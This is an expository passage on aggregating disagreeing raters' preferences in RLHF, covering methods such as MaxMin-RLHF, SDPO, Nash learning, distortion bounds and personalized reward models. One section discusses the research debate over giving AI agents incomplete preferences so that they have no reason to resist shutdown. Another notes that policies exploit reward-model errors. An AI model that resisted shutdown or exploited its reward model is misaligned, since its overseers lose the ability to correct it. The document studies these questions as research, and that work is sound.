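MaxMin-RLHF did better for both groups in every pair. But Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have trained it on equal groups, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. In that row, its lead for the second group is only 2 to 8 points. With 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

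*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that as the minority's share of the data falls, MaxMin-RLHF produces responses that the minority scores significantly lower. The max-min rule can protect a group only if the developer knows what the group wants, and a small group supplies few labels. *SharedRep-RLHF* therefore learns traits the groups share, so each group's reward model can use the other groups' data. When the groups share no traits, it reduces to MaxMin-RLHF.

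*Projection Optimization* (2025) treats max-min as the extreme case of a family of rules for reaching a target set of acceptable rewards. In the short story example, the developer might require at least 5 points for every rater. Any mix of A and B that is between one third and one half A would then be acceptable. Raising the requirement to 5.5 would leave only the mix that is 5/12 A. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also attributes poor service to minorities to the averaging step, but leaves tests on production data to future work.

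More basically, the zero point of each group's Bradley–Terry rewards is arbitrary, but it can determine which group looks worst off in step 4. The developer could instead maximize the smallest gain over the starting policy, which cancels any constant added to a group's rewards. The answer then depends on the starting policy. If that policy writes D, A's share is 2/7 instead of 5/12. The groups' units must still be comparable.

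### Improving on the starting policy with rankings alone

Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, avoid comparing the raters' utilities at all. Their method (SDPO) needs only each rater's ranking of some sampled outputs. It looks for a new policy $\pi$ that is at least as good as the starting policy $\pi_0$ for every rater $j$, whatever utilities lie behind the ranking:

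$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}[r(y)] \quad \text{for every } r \text{ consistent with rater } j\text{'s ranking}.$$

This condition is stricter than requiring each rater to gain in expected utility. All three raters prefer the even mix of A and B to C, but a policy that writes C still can't switch to the mix, because someone with the same ranking as Rater 1 (A, C, B, D) might lose from it. If that person valued A at 9, C at 8 and B at 3, they would lose 2 points on average. The developer gets a guarantee that doesn't depend on estimating utilities correctly, but gives up some changes that everyone would welcome.

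The method goes through the raters in random order. For each one, it takes probability from outputs that all the raters consider worse than that rater's favorite and gives it to the favorite. It then trains the policy towards the resulting distribution. If the starting policy writes each of the four responses 25% of the time, D's share moves to A or B, but C keeps its 25% because no response is better than C for everyone.

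The procedure can miss improvements that meet its own condition, such as a bigger change, to half A and half B. For rater 1, this change raises the chance of getting A from 25% to 50%, keeps the chance of getting A or C at 50%, and raises the chance of avoiding D from 75% to 100%. It also meets the condition for raters 2 and 3.

Farajzadeh and colleagues tested SDPO on a simulated robot that moves from a start to a goal. Both raters preferred short paths, but only one wanted the robot to avoid certain grey regions. The researchers compared SDPO with a policy trained on a weighted sum of the raters' true rewards and with self-play preference optimization (SPO), a relative of Nash learning. The table gives the improvement over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the starting policy's reward. The last two columns give the largest number of pairs in which the rater can prefer the new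 path when 100 new paths are matched one-to-one with 100 old ones.

| Method | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Equal mixture of rewards | Pairs, rater 1 | Pairs, rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.84 | −0.40 | 0.55 | 79.0% | 36.4% |
| SPO | 1.80 | −0.22 | 1.77 | 100.0% | 41.0% |
| SDPO | 0.62 | 0.44 | 1.09 | 100.0% | 98.8% |

Only SDPO helped both raters, though SPO improved the equal mixture of their true rewards by more. The weighted sum is a weak baseline here because it improved that mixture less than SDPO or SPO did, even though it alone trained on the true rewards. Its training may have gone badly.

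Comparing whole distributions can also reveal an improvement that a developer could miss by comparing two models' answers to each prompt side by side. Let A′ and B′ be versions of A and B that every rater scores 0.1 points higher. Suppose one policy writes A′ if a coin lands heads and B′ if it lands tails, while another writes B on heads and A on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the raters disagree about which response is better. But the first policy has equal chances of writing A′ or B′, and the second has equal chances of writing A or B, so every rater prefers the first policy before the toss. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that rationality requires preferring the first option in such cases.

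### Deferring to a person

A developer could have the model ask someone instead of settling the conflict in advance. Benavoli and colleagues model an assistant that can carry out a new option, do nothing, or propose the option and let the person decide. When the assistant is unsure of the person's utilities, asking is always an optimal choice if the person never makes mistakes and asking carries no penalty.

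When asking carries a penalty, the assistant has to weigh that penalty against what it might learn. Suppose it estimates that the new option is 0.3 points better than doing nothing, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Letting the person decide is worth about 0.66 points more on average than going ahead, so the assistant should ask if the penalty is smaller than that. An assistant with no uncertainty would never ask, because it would take the penalty and learn nothing. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep their supervisory role should not penalize the assistant for sending messages.

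Their model deals with uncertainty about what one person wants, though, whereas a panel's raters want different things. Rater 1 would choose A, and rater 2 would choose B. For feedback on a story, it makes sense to ask the user whether they want candour or encouragement, and the raters' conflict then no longer matters much. This doesn't work when the response affects other people, as with a request for dangerous information, because the user's preference is not the only one that counts.

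A model that asked a clarifying question about every unranked pair would also be tiresome, because large panels leave many pairs unranked. The developer can treat the question as another response and have raters score it. If all three raters gave it 6 points, it would rank above the even mix of A and B. If they found it annoying, it might rank below other responses.

### Sequences of acceptable choices

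A developer who accepts any undominated option at each step can still end up with a dominated one. Suppose the developer replaces a policy that writes A with one that writes B, and later replaces that with one that writes A⁻, the flawed version of A that the raters give 9, 1 and 4 points. The order doesn't rank B against either version of A, so both replacements look acceptable. But two raters consider A⁻ worse than A, and none prefers it.

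Requiring everyone to gain at each step would prevent both replacements, but it can also block improvements. If the developer starts with A⁻ and can reach A only by releasing B first, rater 1 vetoes the first step, so the developer keeps A⁻.

This problem has been central to a debate about AI shutdown. Elliott Thornley proposed giving AI agents incomplete preferences so that they would have no reason to resist shutdown. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* recounts that John Wentworth and David Lorell objected that such preferences make agents follow strictly dominated strategies. In the discussion below the post, Wentworth treats an agent with incomplete preferences as a group of subagents who can trade with one another. The three raters have a reason to make such a trade at C. If they vote on A and B separately, someone vetoes each proposal, but all three would sign a binding agreement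 to choose between A and B by coin toss. A group that made every agreement of this kind might act as if it had fixed weights for its members and a complete ranking.

Both losses in the A, B and A⁻ example arise because the developer looks only one step ahead. The vetoes also make the current policy a default that only a unanimous improvement can replace. A developer who compares whole plans can avoid both losses. From A, the available plans end with A, B or A⁻, and A dominates A⁻. From A⁻, the developer can choose the plan that goes through B to A.

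*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* turns this idea into a general rule. It builds on strong maximality, a rule that Bradley (2015) proposes in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Under strong maximality, an agent discards every option it strictly disprefers to another, then any option tied with a discarded one. The post applies this rule to plans and adds a tie-breaker. Among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent may pick any that no other such plan strictly dominated earlier. The post proves that an agent who follows the resulting rule and plans by working backwards from the possible outcomes never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty.

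The post proves that earlier choices don't gradually fill the gaps in the order if no new options appear. If unexpected options do appear, past choices can settle some later ones, but the post proves a limit on how many. That limit assumes that comparability is transitive, which often fails for unanimity orders. In the short story, for example, everyone ranks both A and B above D, but A and B are incomparable, so the limit doesn't apply.

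Wentworth also objects that the agent acts as if its preferences were complete once it has picked a plan. The post's reply is that several plans were acceptable at the start, and that the agent might choose differently next time. This may be enough for Thornley's purpose, which is to stop the agent from caring which of certain outcomes occurs. But if a model writes A for every user, it does little for rater 2 that the developer would also have allowed B. For a deployed model, the developer has to decide how often it writes each response, not just which are acceptable.

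The planning rule also requires remembering earlier alternatives. A developer who compares each new version of a model only with the previous one could go from A to B to A⁻ without noticing that A⁻ is worse than A. The developer would catch the mistake by comparing each new version with every earlier one still available.

### Whether a decision rule brings back the single score

Critics can reasonably ask what the partial order adds if the developer needs another rule to choose a policy. The max-min rule and Danan's rule with $\alpha$ both give every policy a number, and any complete and transitive ranking of a finite list can be written as a list of scores. Even the best max-min policy maximizes a weighted sum for some set of weights.

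Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* argues that systems making high-stakes decisions should nevertheless not have a complete ranking as their objective. It starts from theorems in population ethics showing that no complete ranking of possible populations can satisfy several principles at once that most people find compelling. Together, the principles require a cycle in which each population is at least as good as the next and the last is better than the first. A complete ranking must therefore violate at least one of the principles outright, whereas a partial order can leave some of the comparisons open.

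Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. If the developer leaves only C and A unranked, the other two results still imply that A ranks above C, which contradicts the third result. Eckersley proves that the developer must leave at least two comparisons in any such cycle unranked.

Eckersley also considers giving each comparison a probability instead of leaving it open. In a cycle of $m$ comparisons, at least one must then be violated with probability $1/m$ or more. Picking one of the three voters at random and following that voter's ranking meets this limit exactly, because one voter disagrees with each majority result.

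Eckersley admits that the largest difficulty is knowing how to act when the objective is uncertain. The suggestions include doing nothing, asking for supervision, choosing at random and looking harder for an option that is clearly better. Under one rule, the model takes the action most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by a set margin, and otherwise asks a person. If each of the three raters is equally likely to be right about the story, B has a two-thirds chance of being best and A has a one-third chance. The model would write B if the required margin were 20 percentage points and ask if it were 50. This rule also uses numbers, but it lets the model ask a person instead of always picking an option.

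The critics are right that a developer who always wants one response must add a rule that the raters' agreement doesn't supply. But that rule doesn't have to overturn anything the raters agree on, and the developer can change it without collecting new labels. The partial order also shows where the rule affects the result, though most of this advantage is lost if the developer only uses the order to compute a single training score and then discards it. The order is more useful if the model acts differently when two responses are unranked, such as by showing the user both or asking which kind of feedback they want.

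## Other ways to keep disagreement

For single responses, the unanimity order ranks a pair only when its win rate is 0 or 1. It leaves a pair unranked whether raters split 51–49 or 99–1, although a developer would probably want to treat those splits differently. Several other methods also avoid fitting a single score but keep more information about how raters split.

Win rates can also hide unanimous preferences. In the example of feedback on a weak short story, an even mix of the blunt response A and the encouraging response B beats the hedging response C in 67% of comparisons. This win rate doesn't show that all three raters prefer the mix, as a lottery, to C, whereas a unanimity order built from their utilities records this.

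Training on softer labels loses similar information. *FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues) combines the raters' labels for each pair into one number between 0 and 1, which sets how strongly training favors one response. A value of 0.5 has the same effect whether everyone sees a tie or half the raters strongly prefer each response. The method also gives less weight, sometimes none, to raters who are far from the consensus, so a lone objector who could veto a ranking under unanimity may have no influence.

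### Predicting a spread of scores

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, predicts a probability distribution of scores for each response. In one version, this is a normal distribution with mean $\mu(y)$ and standard deviation $s(y)$. The model assumes that each comparison draws a score for each response independently and that the higher score wins:

$$P(y \succ z) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(z)}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(z)^2}}\right).$$

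Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. Neither version needs to know who gave each label. The spread doesn't vanish with more data, because it represents everything that affects the labels but isn't in the model's input, such as the rater's identity, the criterion they used or a careless mistake.

To measure how much these hidden factors matter across a dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use

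$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}[s(y)^2]},$$

the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. For the raters' utilities in the story example, $r^2$ is 0.38, so disagreement between raters accounts for 62% of the variation.

They tested this measure on an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The last two columns of the table describe ordinary single-score models trained on the same labels.

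| Training labels | $r^2$, normal version | $r^2$, list version | Harmful answer preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 | 25.1% | 68.2% |

In both versions, $r^2$ was lowest when the training data mixed the two criteria, although the labels didn't indicate which criterion they used. This is good evidence that the method can detect conflicting objectives. But a developer needs a comparable dataset to interpret a single $r^2$ value, because 0.53 came from mixed labels in one version and from harmlessness labels alone in the other.

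A separate spread for each response also can't show that rater 1 likes both A and A′ while rater 2 dislikes both. Every rater scores A′ 0.1 points higher than A, but if the predicted means and spreads match the raters' utilities, the formula gives A′ only a 51% chance of beating A.

The developer still has to rank responses by the mean or, more cautiously, by a low percentile. In the story example, a low enough percentile is the lowest utility, so ranking by it selects C, as the max-min rule does. If the distributions were exactly right, ranking by the mean or any percentile would agree with unanimous preferences, but comparisons alone don't determine the distributions.

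### Pairwise calibrated rewards

A developer can instead keep several complete rankings and weight them to reproduce the win rates. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call a set of reward functions pairwise calibrated if the share of functions that prefer one response to another matches the share of raters who do. If function $r_j$ has weight $\alpha_j$, and the weights add up to 1, the error on a pair is

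$$\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\{r_j(y) > r_j(z)\} - P(y \succ z)\Big)^2.$$

The three raters' own utility functions, weighted equally, are perfectly calibrated for the story example. A set of just two rankings is too: B, A, C, D with weight 2/3 and C, A, B, D with weight 1/3. The second ranking puts C, the hedging response, first, which no rater does. The two sets can't be told apart from pairwise labels, and Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that such data can't be used to determine how many people rank each response highest.

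On the order of $1/\varepsilon$ reward functions are provably enough for an average error of $\varepsilon$, however many raters there are. This can be shown by picking $k$ raters at random and weighting their reward functions equally. For a pair with win rate $p$, the sample's win rate has variance $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. The expected error over all pairs is then at most $1/(4k)$, so at least one sample has an error no larger than that. Twenty-five functions are therefore enough for an error of 0.01, or a typical gap of 10 percentage points.

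Finding a good set is harder than proving that one exists. Even for one prompt with known win rates, finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard. Halpern and colleagues use a heuristic instead:

1. Train a reward model to predict the share of raters who preferred each response, instead of the majority's choice.
2. Calculate how far the current set's share is from the raters' share on each pair.
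3. Train another reward model on these remaining errors.
4. Add it to the set, refit all the weights, and repeat from step 2.

Eight models were trained on each of four datasets, three of which had human labels. On new prompts, two to four functions had lower error than any single function could achieve, and the gains tapered off after about six. But this benchmark was easy to beat, because a single function had to predict that everyone would choose the same response, which gives an error of at least 0.16 on a 60–40 split. An ordinary reward model can predict a 60% win rate for that pair through the Bradley–Terry formula. The experiment shows that several rankings can express a split that one ranking can't, but not that they predict win rates better than existing reward models do.

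Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove functions that disagree unusually often with the population without losing too much calibration. This guarantee is weak when disagreement is common. In MultiPref, the majority on a pair averages 63%, so even the best function disagrees with a random rater about 37% of the time. If an outlier is a function with more than three times the lowest possible disagreement, no function can qualify, because its disagreement would have to exceed 100%.

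Perfect calibration preserves unanimity, because if a pair has a win rate of 1, any function that ranks it the other way must have zero weight. Approximate calibration does not guarantee this, because a function with a weight of 0.1 could reverse every unanimous preference and add only 0.01 to the error on each of those pairs. A small set of raters can also make some disputed pairs look unanimous, since 25 randomly chosen raters include nobody from a 2% minority about 60% of the time.

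After training the functions, the developer still has to decide how to use them to generate responses. The developer can train a policy on each function, then show the user every policy's output, let the user choose a policy, or sample one according to the weights.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy on win rates without first giving each response a score. Let $M(y,z) = P(y \succ z) - P(z \succ y)$ be the margin by which raters prefer $y$ to $z$. Two policies then play a game in which each tries to write the response that raters prefer:

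$$\pi^\star \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; z \sim \pi'}\big[M(y,z)\big].$$

Any policy ties with itself on average, so the game's solution never loses on average to another policy. For a single prompt without a KL penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery, which is a probability distribution over the candidates chosen by a voting rule. Language models have too many possible responses for developers to solve the game exactly, so developers approximate the solution by training a model against versions of itself.

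In the story example, B beats every other response by a majority, so the policy trained by Nash learning always writes B, whether B's win rate against each of them is 51% or 99%. Training uses the exact win rates, but the final policy can be as one-sided as a majority vote.

The Nash learning policy mixes responses when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose five raters rank three responses from best to worst. Two rank them X, Y, Z, one ranks them Y, Z, X, and two rank them Z, X, Y. X beats Y by four votes to one, Y beats Z by three to two, and Z beats X by three to two. The policy produces Z 60% of the time and X and Y 20% each. With these probabilities, no response has an advantage over the policy.

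*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that the policy mixes responses exactly when no response beats all the others by a majority. It also shows that a response that does becomes unlikely as the number of responses $n$ grows. With three raters, the chance falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. This result assumes that raters draw their rankings at random from a model in which no response has an overwhelming advantage, which isn't the case when raters recognize one answer as correct.

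Liu and colleagues describe this mixing as preserving minority preferences. It avoids always writing the same response, but the probabilities depend on the margins between responses, not on how many people favor each one. In the story example, Rater 1 is a third of the panel, yet the mix never includes A, the response Rater 1 favors.

Without a KL penalty, Nash learning respects unanimity over single responses, for much the same reason the Borda count does. If every rater considers one response worse than another, a policy that sometimes produces the worse one would lose to a policy that produces the better one instead.

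Nash learning can select a response that every rater values less than a lottery over other responses. Suppose each of three raters gives 9 points to a different response and 0 to the other two, and all three give 2 points to a bland fourth response. The bland response beats each of the others by two votes to one, so Nash learning always selects it. Choosing among the other three with equal probability gives every rater an average of 3 points, so the unanimity order over lotteries ranks that lottery above the bland response.

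### How much average utility is lost

Distortion measures how badly a method can do when it is given raters' choices but not their utilities. It is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means the method might achieve only half the best possible average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate it for raters whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and who choose $y$ over $z$ with probability $\sigma\big(b(u(y)-u(z))\big)$. A larger $b$ means raters choose the response with higher utility more reliably.

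With unlimited data, the distortion of Nash learning is

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}.$$

No method can guarantee lower distortion from one comparison per rater when there are many responses. Without a KL limit, the distortion of a single Bradley–Terry score is at most the square of this lowest value and, for large $b$, at least about $b$.

| $b$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | Upper bound for a single score |
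|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | >99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as raters become more reliable because their choices then reveal less about the strength of their preferences. Suppose $b = 5$, and 20% of raters value one response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80% value that response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. Every comparison splits about 50–50, so a method with one comparison per rater can't identify the special response. Its average utility is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for the others, so choosing any other response reduces average utility by a factor of 2.5.

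The proof for Nash learning replaces the curved sigmoid with straight lines. Let $U(\pi)$ be the average utility of the learned policy and $U(\pi^\dagger)$ that of the best one. The learned policy wins at least half its comparisons with the best policy, and Gölz and colleagues show that this implies

$$0 \le b\big[L\,U(\pi) - \ell\,U(\pi^\dagger)\big], \qquad L = \tfrac14, \quad \ell = \frac{\sigma(b)-\tfrac12}{b}.$$

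$L$ is the slope of the sigmoid at zero, and $\ell$ is its average slope between 0 and $b$. Rearranging gives $U(\pi^\dagger)/U(\pi) \le L/\ell$, and $L/\ell$ equals the formula above. The argument also works when both policies must stay close to the starting model.

A single score can do much worse under that restriction. Suppose $b = 5$, and 97% of raters value response E at 0.2, F at 0 and G at 1. The other 3% value F at 1 and both E and G at 0. Raters prefer E to F 71% of the time. But they prefer F to G 3.6% of the time and E to G only 3.2% of the time, because the 3% strongly prefer F to G. If almost all the training comparisons involve G, the fitted score puts F above E.

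This error is harmless if the policy can write G. If the starting model almost never writes G, a KL limit may leave only E and F as realistic choices. The policy then favors F, with an average utility of 0.03, over E, with 0.19. In such cases, the distortion can grow exponentially with $b$, and it can be unlimited even for a fixed $b$ if developers choose the pairs in a correlated way. Nash learning avoids this problem because it compares the available policies with each other.

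These bounds concern average utility in the worst case, so they don't predict the loss on ordinary data. They also assume everyone's utilities are on a common scale, which the unanimity order doesn't require. But a developer who is free to pick any undominated response has no comparable guarantee. A response is still undominated if one rater in a thousand slightly prefers it to all others and everyone else values it at zero.

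### The cost of learning every pair

Nash learning needs a model that predicts the win rate between any two responses. The October 2026 paper *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* argues that such a model needs more labels than a reward model and leaves larger errors for a policy to exploit. Training pushes the policy toward responses that the model overrates, so the model's largest errors matter more than its average error.

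In the paper's toy case, the general model needs about 1.4 times as many labels per pair to reach the same 95% guarantee when there are four responses, and 37 times as many when there are 100.

The toy case favors the reward model. It excludes majority cycles, and its general model can't share information between pairs as a neural network can. In the paper's experiments, five pairwise models together picked the wrong response in 24% of new comparisons, according to the language model that supplied the labels. Their error rate was 41% on the tenth of comparisons where they disagreed most with each other. The experiments didn't include a single-score model, so the claim that pairwise models are easier to exploit rests on the toy case.

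### Personal and group rewards

When a response affects only the person who asked for it, a developer may not need to combine raters at all. Variational preference learning estimates a short list of numbers $z$ for each user and gives it to a shared reward model. An encoder reads the user's past comparisons and produces a normal distribution $q_i$ over possible values of $z$. Training then maximizes

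$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_i}\big[\log P(\text{labels}_i \mid z)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_i \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the user's choices, and the second keeps $q_i$ close to a standard normal distribution. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) describes a simple version in which $z$ adjusts the choice scores of a shared model.

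This can fail when each user has given only a few labels. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that a very flexible reward model may then ignore $z$. The penalty pushes every user's distribution back to the same starting point, and the method reverts to a single reward for everyone. Their modified training reduces this collapse and improves predictions.

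*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) tracks the uncertainty in its estimate of each user's preferences. Each past comparison yields a normal distribution, and the method multiplies these distributions, so four equally informative comparisons give half the standard deviation of one. But better estimates help only if people's preferences differ in ways that the model can learn. In PRISM-X, adapting a model to each person's earlier ratings improved it only marginally.

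Modeling groups takes less data from each person. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses one comparison per user and a list of groups that may overlap. With six groups, training a separate policy for every combination could require 64 policies. The paper's method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), instead keeps one distribution over responses for each group and mixes the distributions of all the groups a user belongs to. After the user's comparison, it updates those groups' distributions and their mixing weights.

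With enough data, no fixed distribution over responses beats the GLHF policy by more than a small margin on average within any listed group. The total number of users needed depends much less on the number of groups than on the group's share of the population. It is inversely proportional to that share, so a guarantee for a 5% minority needs 20 times as many users as one for the whole population.

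The guarantee is loose in practice. With four responses, six groups, a KL limit of 0.5 and 100,000 users, it ensures with 95% confidence only that no alternative wins more than about 73% of comparisons within a 10% minority. This figure applies when each comparison includes a response from the current policy, a design that needs less data than choosing pairs at random.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people and on language-model ratings of six answers to a science question. They compared each policy with the best fixed distribution for each group. The table gives the ratio of average utilities for the worst-served group, where lower is better.

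| Policy | Coffee | Science answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of each option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

GLHF served the worst-off group best in both tests, but in the coffee test it did only slightly better than choosing at random, and random choice did better than Nash learning. The researchers picked some of the groups because their preferences were unusual in a reserved sample, which gives a group-based method more room to help. GLHF gives no separate guarantee to a minority that isn't one of the listed groups.

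The guarantee also does not enforce unanimity. GLHF can tailor its responses to different groups, so it can outperform every fixed distribution and still sometimes write a response that everyone considers worse than another.

### How the methods compare

The table assumes accurate estimates and no KL penalty. "Respects unanimity" refers to single responses.

| Method | Respects unanimity | Needs rater identities | Yields a decision | Shows where people disagree |
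|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity order | Yes | Yes, to separate noise from lasting disagreement | Only with an added rule | Yes, but not how many people are on each side |
| Distributional preference learning | Yes, if the distributions are exact | No | Yes, after choosing the mean or a percentile | Marks disputed responses, but not who prefers what |
| Pairwise calibrated rewards | Yes, if calibration is perfect | No, but needs several labels per pair | Several policies, with a rule for using them | Yes, with the share on each side |
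| Variational preference learning | Only if every personal reward does | Yes, for each user's past choices | Yes, for each user | Only by comparing users' rewards |
| GLHF | Not guaranteed | Group membership only | Yes, for each combination of groups | Only by comparing groups |
| Nash learning | Yes | No | Yes | In the win rates, but usually not in the policy |

None of these methods automatically shows users that raters disagree. The developer has to build that into the product, for example by displaying responses from two calibrated policies with the share of raters who support each.

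For single responses, accurate win rates contain the unanimity order, because a developer can pick out the pairs with a win rate of 0 or 1. The order adds information only when it covers lotteries. If a developer has enough labels from each identified rater to fit separate utility functions, they can calculate both the win rates and the unanimity order over lotteries.
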